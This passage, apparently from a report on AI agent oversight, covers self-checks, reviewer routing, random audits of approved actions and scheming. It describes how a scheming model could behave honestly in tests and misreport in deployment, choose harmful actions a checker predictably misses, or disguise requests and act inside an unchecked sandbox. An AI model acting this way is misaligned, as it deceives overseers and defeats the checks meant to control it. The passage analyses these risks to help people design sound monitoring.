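This kind of routing cannot catch an error that the first check accepts, because the error never reaches the stronger reviewer. A developer can look for such errors by reviewing a random sample of approved actions. With 17 harmful actions among roughly 9,900 approved ones, a sample of 500 would contain about one on average, so small samples will often contain none. Random review is therefore more useful for finding new kinds of failure than for estimating a low miss rate.

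Self-checks are easiest to justify where mistakes are easy to undo. Claude Code edits files within a project without running the classifier, because version control can restore the files. Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important criterion for letting an agent act alone. When an action can't be undone, a coupled check is a weak substitute for an outside test or careful human review.

### Honest errors and deliberate misreporting

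All these estimates concern honest errors, in which the model approves a wrong answer or harmful action because it fails to recognise the problem. A model could also recognise the problem and approve the action anyway, for example to help another copy of itself pursue a goal that its developer doesn't share. Researchers call the strategic pursuit of such goals *scheming*.

The own-error odds ratios do not measure this risk, because the models in the medical audit had no evident reason to approve an answer they judged wrong, and the prompt did not tell them who wrote it. A scheming model could also report honestly during a test and misreport only in deployment, so a low false acceptance rate in the test could be falsely reassuring.

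A check's average miss rate is also a poor estimate of how often it would miss deliberate harm. If a check misses 30% of unintentional errors, a model that can predict which kinds it misses could choose only harmful actions of those kinds, and the check would miss nearly all of them. Using a different model as the checker does not remove this risk if the first model can predict the checker's mistakes too.

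Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI say that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, because a model that hides its intent could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check. They recommend additional methods, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tuned its classifier to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, but it can block a harmful command regardless of why the agent issued it.

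Khullar and colleagues point out that a model that goes easy on its own work resembles one that is colluding with itself, even when it is very unlikely to be scheming. A model that accepts its own errors too readily is therefore not showing strong evidence of scheming. Proving that a model is not scheming also would not show that its self-check is independent.
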